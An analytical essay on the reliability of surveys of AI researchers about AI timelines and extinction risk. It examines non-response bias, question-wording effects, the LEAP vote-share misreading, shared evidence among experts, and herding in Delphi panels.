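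The headline response rate can also overstate participation. Zhang and colleagues could use only 296 responses for the forecasts, or 11% of the people they contacted, mostly because the other respondents had skipped those questions. In the ESPAI, 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022 and 95% did in 2023. On average, 96% of those who saw a question in the 2023 survey answered it. The 15% response rate for 2023 excludes researchers whom the invitation never reached. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 and had 1,607 messages bounce. The 2,778 respondents are 13% of the original list.

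The ESPAI team tried to keep researchers' opinions about AI risk from affecting whether they responded. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but it linked to past surveys and named some of the organizers and their institutions, so recipients could have found out more. The team sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders, and paid $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. Payment and reminders help most if they bring in people without strong feelings about the subject.

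Before offering the payment to everyone, the team offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. An experiment like this can also show whether non-response affects the results. The two groups start out with the same mix of opinions, so if their average answers differ, the people who responded because of the money must think differently from those who would have answered anyway. But each pilot group contained only about 1,000 people. At a 15% response rate, that is about 150 answers per group, so chance alone could easily produce a 10-point gap between them. In the FAQ, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see how the results change.

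The most direct check for non-response bias is to ask non-respondents again. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this for their survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pressing 28 non-respondents and getting three answers. Even if all three had agreed with the original respondents, that would prove very little, because if 40% of non-respondents held a quite different view, there would still be a 22% chance that none of the three did. The 25 who didn't respond the second time may also be the ones who differ most.

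Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, which makes it possible to check whether those who replied again had started out with different views. Eighty-four replied, and 49 could be matched to their earlier answers. In 2016, those 49 had together given a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062, compared with 2058 for the full 2016 group. The gap is small for a question on which researchers disagree by decades, but a sample of 49 allows only a rough comparison. It also includes only people who had agreed to take a survey at least once.

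### Comparing the people who answered with those who didn't

Survey teams usually can't find out what non-respondents think, but they can compare their characteristics with those of respondents. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who answered in 2023 and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Academics and researchers with fewer or less-cited papers were also overrepresented in the 2019 survey.

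A gap in response rates between groups biases the result only if the groups also disagree, and on AI risk they mostly don't. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. On a related question, about advanced AI turning out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", 57.8% of all respondents gave a chance of at least 5%, compared with 59.0% of those with over 1,000 citations and 48.0% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field, the lowest figure. Women expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they were only about one in ten of the researchers. If their share of the sample fell from 10% to 6.6%, the result could move by at most 3.4 percentage points, even if every woman disagreed with every man.

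Researchers who studied in Asia are the only group that clearly both responded less often and held different views. Their median probability for extinction or a similar outcome was 10%, twice that of Europeans and North Americans, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. Grace points out that correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's results more worrying.

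These comparisons make it unlikely that the shortage of senior people, industry researchers or women explains the ESPAI's results, but opinion could still be linked to response within each group. If 17.2% of people who hold a view and 13.5% of those who don't answer the survey in every country, at every level of seniority and in both sexes, and the view is equally common in all these groups, respondents and non-respondents will have the same demographic makeup. The survey will still overstate how common the view is by 6 points. Pollsters may have had this problem among Republicans in 2020.

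Interest in AI risk is the trait most likely to cause non-response bias in these surveys, but public profiles don't record it. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. On the "extremely bad" question, one table in the paper shows that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave more than a 10% chance. Another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is hard to reconcile with 71% of them being above 10%. Despite this discrepancy, interest and worry seem to go together. If interested people are also more likely to answer, the survey will overstate the profession's concern.

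### The dispute over the 5% median

Half of the 2023 respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more, a result that drew headlines in January 2024. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers argued that the survey was biased toward alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many of them seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for extra work. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. Critics also objected that some of the survey's funding came from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible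 threat to humanity's survival.

These complaints affect the 5% figure in different ways. Dietterich's refusal is a clear case of non-response bias, since he stayed out because of his opinion. Mitchell suspects that people with crowded inboxes are missing and that junior people are over-represented. Highly cited researchers did respond less often, but those who answered were about as worried as everyone else. Van Erven took the survey but objects to its wording, which he says invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Funding could affect the result only by influencing who answered or how the team wrote the questions. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of it went to paying respondents to reduce non-response bias.

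Her main defence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Somebody who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a view of it. This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts didn't create the 5% median. It is weaker evidence that the absence of sceptics didn't raise it, because sceptics who declined the survey are missing from every group of respondents.

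Grace also argues that few people left because of the questions. Of the 3,270 who opened the 2023 survey, 492 answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before having to give an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. In 2022 she sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and all of them got similar response rates. She says this wasn't a careful experiment. Similar rates also wouldn't rule out an effect on who responded, since a logo could attract some worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics.

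On the "extremely bad" question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. Non-response bias could have produced that majority from a true share of 50% among all invited researchers if those who would say 5% or more answered the survey at a rate of 17.3% and the rest at 12.7%, a response correlation of about 0.07. Differences of that size are common, and the gap in response rates between industry and academia was larger. For the true share to be only 25%, the rates would have to be about 35% and 8%. A vague invitation seems unlikely to have made one group four times as likely to answer as the other.

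In 2024 the team gave people a link for explaining why they didn't want to take part. Twelve used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI or too much attention to long-term risks. Grace takes this to suggest that about 10% of non-respondents might have similar reasons, though she doubts the share is that high. If all of those people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, the 57.8% would fall to about 53%. If the true share of refusers were two in twelve, that figure would fall to just under 50%. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show which share is closer to the truth.

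The claim that a majority of these researchers see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction could be wrong by a modest margin, but it is much safer to say that a large fraction of them do. The median is also less sensitive to non-response than it looks, because so many people answer exactly 5%. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the least concerned had dropped out or skipped the extinction questions as often as the 2023 completion rates allow. But the 2019 survey, which had a similar population and a higher response rate, found a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 5% in the ESPAI before and after it. The 2019 survey used a somewhat less demanding definition of human-level machine intelligence, and it is not clear how much of the gap this explains.

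Results from the fourth round of the ESPAI, which Grace ran in 2024, would help to show how stable the figure is. They were still "coming soon" when she wrote her reply in October 2025.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

Even if everyone invited had answered, the results would depend on who was invited. Mitchell pointed out that the 2023 ESPAI left out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Researchers who published there could take part only if they had also published at one of the six chosen venues. Grace and colleagues checked whether adding four of those venues in 2023 had changed the results. Authors from the two original venues and those from the new ones differed by about three months in when they expected high-level machine intelligence, and by about six years on the full automation of labour, which respondents placed around 2116. But all six venues are mainly technical,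 so the check can't show how ethics specialists would have answered.

The range of answers across other groups is much wider. The table includes figures that Grace and colleagues collected from earlier surveys.

| Group | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, authors at six AI venues | Chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 5% (10% in one version) |
| Zhang and colleagues, authors at two conferences, 2019 | Chance that human-level AI turns out "extremely bad" | Median 2% |
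| XPT, AI experts, 2022 | Chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| XPT, experts on existential risk in general | The same | Median 4.75% |
| XPT, superforecasters | The same | Median 0.38% |
| Authors at computational linguistics conferences, 2022 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |

A self-selected audience at Harvard gave a mean of roughly 50%, ten times the ESPAI's median. Part of that gap may come from comparing a mean with a median. If six people say 5% and four say 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 39%. The rest could easily come from self-selection, since people who choose to attend an event and then answer a question about AI risk are likely to be interested in it already. A large response correlation is most plausible in this kind of sample, and recruiting a larger audience in the same way wouldn't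 correct for it.

The UCL survey seems to point the other way, since researchers answering its open question rarely mentioned existential threat. Grace objects to its 4% response rate, to the exclusion of 20% of completed surveys, and to how the team chose whom to invite. She is defending a rival survey, but the first two figures would be a concern in any study. Even so, non-response may not be the main reason for the difference. An open question measures what comes to mind first, while everyone who takes the ESPAI is asked for a probability. A researcher who worries mostly about misinformation could leave extinction out of the first answer and still put it at 5% in the second, so both results can be accurate for the same people. In the ESPAI, more than half of respondents found the spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning.

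In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. How well that describes the profession depends on whom the organizers invited, what the invitation said and how many people replied. For example, if half of those invited were in favour, and 5.4% of them replied compared with 4.6% of the rest, the overall response rate would be 5% and the survey would show 54% in favour.

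## Question wording as a shared source of error

Survey answers depend on a question's wording, order and scale as well as on what people think, an influence known as a framing effect. Meng's formula for non-response leaves this out because it assumes that recorded answers match what people really think. Every respondent reads the same question, so wording that pushes answers upward also raises their average. Even a survey answered by every AI researcher would have this error.

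In the notation used earlier, the average effect of a wording is part of the shared error $b$. Differences in how strongly people react to it are part of the individual errors $e_i$. Wording is easier to study than non-response because a survey team can give different versions of a question to random groups. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause. Katja Grace's team built several such comparisons into the ESPAI.

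### Dates for tasks and dates for occupations

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence"), and another 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation ("full automation of labor"). The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. Earlier surveys also found large gaps, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

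The two events should happen close together. An occupation is a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Respondents may have thought the events were less closely related, in which case some of the gap reflects real opinions about two different events. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation version first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate could easily make full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap.

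Another comparison changed only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the chance reached 50% after 17 years in the group that gave years and after 34 years in the group that gave probabilities.

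The raw answers have the same pattern. The medians in the table come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). They differ slightly from 17 and 34 because they are calculated directly from the answers, without curve fitting.

| Milestone | Median answer when people supplied years | Median answer when people supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% chance in 20 years | 50% chance within 40 years |
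| Every occupation | 50% chance in 70 years | 10% chance within 50 years |

A journalist who saw only the top left answer could report that researchers expect machines to match them by about 2043, while one who saw only the bottom right answer could report that they think this is unlikely before 2073.

The effect also appears for ordinary jobs. The median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by then. But about 85% of the respondents who were instead asked when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier. One possible reason is that a list of periods ending 40 or 50 years away makes a long wait seem normal, but the survey didn't test this.

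Wording didn't cause the change in opinion between surveys, however, because even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### Four questions about extinction

Everyone in the 2023 survey split 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also answered a more direct question, chosen at random from three.

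| Outcome | Answers | Share giving at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

Some of this variation is reasonable. A 100-year limit leaves out later disasters, so it should lower the estimate. But losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from losing control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. The question about losing control still got higher estimates, with a median of 10% instead of 5%. The difference between 51% and 47% could be chance, since its standard error is about 2.4 points, or extinction may seem more likely when the question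 supplies a cause.

A range of 38% to 51% is fairly narrow compared with a gap of 69 years. Some changes of wording make no difference. When Grace and colleagues asked whether society should give AI safety research higher priority, they showed half of the respondents an extra example, about bias in AI systems, and it didn't affect the results.

All four extinction questions asked for a percentage, however, so comparing them can't reveal what the percentage format itself does to the answers.

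### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT. The original study, in its 2023 working paper on the tournament, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

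The researchers then surveyed the same pool of people again, this time showing them ten examples of known probabilities. These included a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Respondents estimated each risk by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million.

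The experiment changed both the number format and the examples, so it can't separate their effects. People were also answering for the second time. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested a better test, which would show one group the rare events as percentages and another group everyday events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance that a die lands on 5.

Both changes could plausibly affect people's answers. Most percentages that people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone who considers extinction very unlikely but possible might write 1% or 5%. If the same person sees the odds of dying from lightning, 1 in 20 looks very high by comparison, and they might write one in a million. In a podcast interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan called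 herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

The low numbers aren't necessarily better. When Karger's team removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant "very unlikely" without having a particular number in mind. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also warns against comparing odds such as 1 in 500 and 1 in 700, because readers may take the larger denominator for the larger risk. But it considers frequencies more useful than percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

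Nobody had tried the experiment on superforecasters or AI experts when Karger gave the interview in September 2024. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues likewise suggest that technical training may protect their respondents from the effect. They add that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, which would be unexpected if practice with rare events lowered the numbers. But thinking about AI risk is not the same as practice with rare events, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to think about its risks.

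Even if the change of format lowered expert estimates by a factor of only 1,000, a 3% chance of extinction from AI would become about 1 in 33,000.

### The LEAP scenario question

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI development by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and find new cures for cancer on its own. The scenarios covered what AI could do, whether or not people used it.

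Panellists then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made by then. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In their November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. For the LEAP question, let $p$ be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Let $q_1$ be the share of the panel that the expert expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and $q_0$ the share if it isn't. The expert's best prediction is

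$$\text{share} = p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0.$$

Suppose $p$ is 23%, $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 20%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (titotal, 2025) uses these figures in a similar calculation. The predicted share is then 0.207 + 0.154, or 36%. An expert who expected the same behaviour from the panel but answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. With $q_1$ at 70% and $q_0$ at 5%, the same answer would imply a 28% chance. The predicted share is sure to equal the probability only if the expert expects the whole panel to agree and to be right.

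The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average share, as in the formula. Under absolute error, the best answer in the first example would be 20%, the share in the more likely case, and it would stay at 20% for any $p$ below one half.

Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), and titotal contacted the institute about it. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its online announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

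The institute defends the question itself by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can reward accurate predictions. Karger adds that the panel's judgment is more trustworthy than one stubborn member's, who might say "rapid" whatever happens. But titotal points out that an expert who expects rapid progress and one who thinks the panel will vote at random could give the same answer. Asking experts for their own probability as well as their prediction of the panel's vote would distinguish the two.

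Correcting the report could not fix answers from forecasters who had misread the question. The scenario question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. If many others did too, the 23% mixes vote shares and probabilities in unknown proportions. This was one of 18 questions, and Karger says the error has no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

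Bouchard also argues that calling the slowest scenario "slow" raises panellists' expectations, because they treat it as a minimum even though it already contains a good deal of progress. The correction doesn't address this argument. An author of the LEAP report replied that "best matching" lets people choose the slow scenario even if they expect less progress than it describes. The author added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that adding scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse.

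Nobody can tell from a single version how much the scenarios moved the answers. The LEAP team could find out by giving a random half of the panel a list that includes a scenario with almost no progress. The author said that LEAP was testing framing and that results would follow. The actual pace of AI until 2030 won't reveal the size of this effect, because a misleading set of options can push answers toward the truth by accident.

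### Averaging over several wordings

Asking a question in several ways and averaging the results reduces the errors that differ between wordings, but not the errors they share. Averaging across respondents has the same limitation.

Two wordings of a question about high-level machine intelligence gave forecasts of 17 and 34 years, which average 25.5 years. If it arrives after 25 years, the first forecast was 8 years too early, the second was 9 years too late, and the average is off by only half a year. If it arrives after 10 years, both forecasts were too late, by 7 and 24 years, and the average is off by 15.5 years, more than twice the error of the better forecast.

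Grace and colleagues combine the two answer formats in their headline forecasts but report tasks and occupations separately. Adamczewski pools tasks and occupations into a single curve, which reaches 50% in 2073, and uses medians where the survey team used means. News coverage has mostly quoted the date for tasks, which is earlier, and Adamczewski argues that a single figure makes it harder to pick whichever date is convenient. That is an advantage, but few people would recognize 2073 as an answer to either question, and Adamczewski is only moderately confident in the choice.

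An average across question wordings also depends on how many versions of each kind the survey team wrote. The midpoint of 2047 and 2116 is about 2082. If the team added a second occupation question and got 2116 again, the average of the three would move to 2093, even if no respondent had changed their forecast.

For tiny probabilities, the method of averaging can matter more than the number of wordings. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1 in 17,000.

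Averaging across versions of a question does not correct for a premise they all share. If asking for percentages raises every estimate of extinction risk, combining the four ESPAI questions will give a steadier number that is just as inflated. In both answer formats for high-level machine intelligence, respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Combining the two formats therefore would not account for a world war, which could delay the technology well beyond either forecast.

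### Finding the more accurate wording

A wording experiment measures the difference between two errors. If two answer formats give estimates of 17 and 34 years, and the true waiting time is $T$ years, their errors are $17 - T$ and $34 - T$. These differ by 17 years whatever $T$ is, so the experiment can't show which format is closer to the truth.

A gap between the answers to two wordings of the same question can show that at least one answer is wrong and give a minimum size for the error. If the answers are 17 years apart, the worse one must be off by at least 8.5 years. In the survey of the public, one of the two medians for extinction must be off by a factor of at least about 870. Grace and colleagues accept that framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of their own combined forecasts.

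To find out which question format produces more accurate estimates, researchers need questions with known answers. Karger describes an experiment in which people estimate the chance of dying from causes such as lightning, and the team compares their answers with death records. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats improve accuracy for rare events.

Karger demonstrated the idea in the interview by asking the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised it to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate and made it more accurate, whereas estimates fell in the survey of the public. Choosing a format for extinction questions because it works best for bee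 stings would still assume that people make similar mistakes about both.

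## Common information and assumptions among experts

Experts who answer a well-worded question separately can still make the same mistake, because they have read many of the same papers and usually know roughly what their colleagues think. A better sample or question won't remove this kind of error, because it lies in what the experts believe.

### One trend line, counted ten times

Suppose ten forecasters estimate when AI will reach a milestone, and the true answer is 2040. All ten have read the same published trend, which points to 2050. Each has also seen something that the others haven't, such as results from their own lab, and this private evidence points to a different year for each person. Both kinds of evidence have an error with a standard deviation of 10 years, so each forecaster sensibly gives them equal weight. Forecaster $i$ reports

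$$x_i = \frac{P + S_i}{2},$$

where $P$ is the year suggested by the public trend and $S_i$ the year suggested by the private evidence.

If some of the ten private signals are too early and others too late, but they average exactly 2040, the correct year, then the mean forecast is 2045, halfway between 2040 and the trend's date of 2050. Half of the trend's ten-year error remains in the mean, and it would still remain with ten thousand forecasters.

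Nobody in this example has handled their own evidence badly, but averaging the forecasts doesn't remove the error because the trend is counted once for every forecaster. The trend gets half of the total weight, while each private signal gets a twentieth. Someone who could see all eleven pieces of evidence would weight them equally and arrive at about 2041.

The table gives the typical error over many questions like this one, assuming the errors in the eleven pieces of evidence are unrelated.

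| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One forecaster | 7.1 years |
| Mean of ten forecasters | 5.2 years |
| Mean of an unlimited number of forecasters | 5.0 years |
| Equal average of all eleven pieces of evidence | 3.0 years |

The forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 5 years. An analyst who treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.6 years for their mean, less than a third of the true standard error. Some pooling methods are designed to discount the public evidence, but using them requires knowing or estimating how much of it the forecasters shared.

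Forecasters don't always draw the same conclusion from the same fact. In LEAP's ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, they predicted when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The AI company Anthropic had recently withheld a model called Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters who expected an early restriction took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected a later one argued that governments don't need to act when companies hold back voluntarily. If a fact moves some forecasts up and others down, much of its effect cancels in the average.

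### A premise behind every forecast

An expert's estimate of AI risk depends on how fast the expert thinks AI will progress. The same LEAP survey shows this because respondents estimated the risk of a catastrophe separately under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI only assists human workers, and in the rapid one, it at least matches the best of them at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

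As mentioned earlier, the median expert's estimates for 2100 were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose these are the only two scenarios, and let $q$ be the chance of rapid progress. The overall risk is then

$$\text{risk} = q \times 10\% + (1-q) \times 2\%.$$

With $q$ at 25% the risk is 4%, and with $q$ at 60% it is 6.8%. These combined figures are illustrative, not a LEAP result, because they leave out the panel's middle scenario and treat two medians as if one person held both views. The table extends the calculation to the other dates in the survey.

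| Catastrophe from AI by | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid | Illustration: 25% chance of rapid progress | Illustration: 60% chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 4.0% | 6.8% |

Suppose every expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 25% when the evidence supports 60%. All their estimates for 2100 will then be 2.8 percentage points too low, even if they have judged the danger of each scenario correctly. Only resolved forecasts can show whether experts have misjudged the pace of AI.

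The assumed speed of progress also affects forecasts that have little to do with mass death. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031 if progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts also thought more large democracies might become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. An expert's forecasts about crime, democracy and catastrophe may therefore be consistent with each other and still all be wrong in the same direction, so their consistency is poor evidence that any one of them is right.

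Asking about each scenario separately lets readers apply their own view of how fast AI will progress, but the answers still depend on other premises the experts share. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. If rapid progress also brought much better defences, both sides could be overestimating the risk in that scenario. Panellists did disagree about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI killed a tenth of humanity. The spread of the answers reflects disagreements like this one, but not the uncertainty in a premise that everyone accepts.

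Some premises also depend on each other. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) describes three views that many people working on AI safety have come to share: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will soon produce systems far more capable than people, and those systems will transform the world almost at once. If automating research speeds up progress only slightly, people who hold all three views will probably predict both the far more capable systems and the transformation too early, and surveying more of them would not correct that error.

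### Professional habits

Researchers who have read different papers may still lean the same way, because their training taught them which claims a serious scientist makes. AI has been through several "winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising more than it could deliver. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls that academics became much more cautious as a result and preferred rigorous results to predictions. Conitzer attended a 2017 meeting in Asilomar as one of the academics, who disliked the kind of speculation that futurists there enjoyed. Conitzer thinks academics are still a little more cautious than others, although the groups are now harder to tell apart.

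If this habit affects survey answers, it probably makes academics' forecast dates later than their evidence suggests. One researcher's recollection can't show how much later. The habit could also make a survey's forecasts earlier, since the most cautious people may refuse to give dates and leave the question to colleagues who enjoy speculating.

Such caution was reasonable when academics learned it. As Conitzer describes it, AI researchers used to learn from experience that their methods would disappoint them when applied to the scale and messiness of the real world. More recently, some approaches have worked much better than researchers expected. Caution that once improved forecasts could now make them worse, and researchers who trained in the earlier period would tend to err in the same direction.

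### Seeing each other's answers

Even experts who start with different evidence can make similar errors if they see what the others have said. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in twelve groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six facts, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006, answering each question five times in a row.

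The students answered two of the questions without seeing one another's answers. For another two, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two, they saw everyone's individual estimates. The researchers rotated the questions among these conditions. They paid students for every estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer estimates and nothing for agreeing with the group.

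When students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate became only slightly more accurate, if at all. The true value also lay nearer the edge of the group's range, about one place further from the middle of the twelve ordered estimates than in groups that could not see others' answers. The students nevertheless became more confident.

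Members of the groups shared an error before they saw one another's answers. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean as the group's estimate, because a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary average. On the question about murders, the true figure was 198, the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, and their geometric mean was 174. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. Seeing other people's estimates then removed much of the disagreement that might have led an outsider to distrust the group's answer.

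The students' own estimates still became more accurate on average. By the identity given earlier, if the spread of the estimates shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the students' average error must shrink too. This supports the objection in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (Farrell 2011), to which Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) replied with a warning about "collective tunnel vision". The two positions are compatible, since a student who wants one good answer should look at what the others wrote, but a researcher who plans to average the answers gains little from letting them look.

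*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that some other experiments found better individual and group estimates, while others found herding and systematic bias. The effect of social influence seems to depend on the starting guesses, as in the Zurich data. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses made the average they saw too high. Following it pulled them up towards the truth, which explains why the group's error fell slightly. With different questions, following the average could have increased the error.

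### What agreement in a Delphi study would prove

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and the reasons for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk. Most questions went only to panellists who knew the risk in question. Panellists saw charts of earlier ratings and their peers' written comments, and could then revise their own ratings. They received this feedback on the severity of each risk in the third round.

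For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel on average estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments take no extra precautions. The figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. "Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similarly severe harm to things like democracy, so these estimates aren't comparable with LEAP's.

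The case for the method is that some disagreement is only confusion. If two experts define "power centralization" differently, reading each other's comments may reveal this, and their ratings will then agree for a good reason. Comments may also point out evidence an expert missed. Because the comments are anonymous, experts feel less pressure to agree with a famous colleague.

Panellists could also move closer together without learning anything, because an unusual rating feels uncomfortable next to a chart of everyone else's. And the panel can appear to converge even if nobody changes their mind. Of the 272 experts, 58 didn't complete all three rounds. If the people who left were mostly those who disagreed with the majority, the final answers would be closer together than the first ones. Lorenz and colleagues could measure the effect of feedback because some students answered five times without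 seeing any. In the Delphi study every panellist saw feedback, so readers can't tell from the agreement in the last round which of these things happened.

The feedback can also become a shared source of information. For each risk, panellists could read an AI-generated summary of the comments, displayed above them. If a summary overemphasised one argument, everyone who relied on it would have been misled in the same way. Recruitment may have had a similar effect, since some panellists joined after a colleague nominated them, and colleagues tend to know the same evidence.

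Even after feedback, the panel agreed on some questions but not others. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most were exactly on it. The panel reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating for a group's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". On severity, the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, the estimate that matters most for extreme risk. They disagreed especially about risks such as misaligned AI, which have no comparable cases in history.

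### Months of debate without convergence

The XPT is stronger evidence that experts don't simply copy each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation in which the participants exchanged millions of words. Karger and colleagues, in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), wrote that the project's "most puzzling scientific question" was why rational forecasters still hadn't converged.

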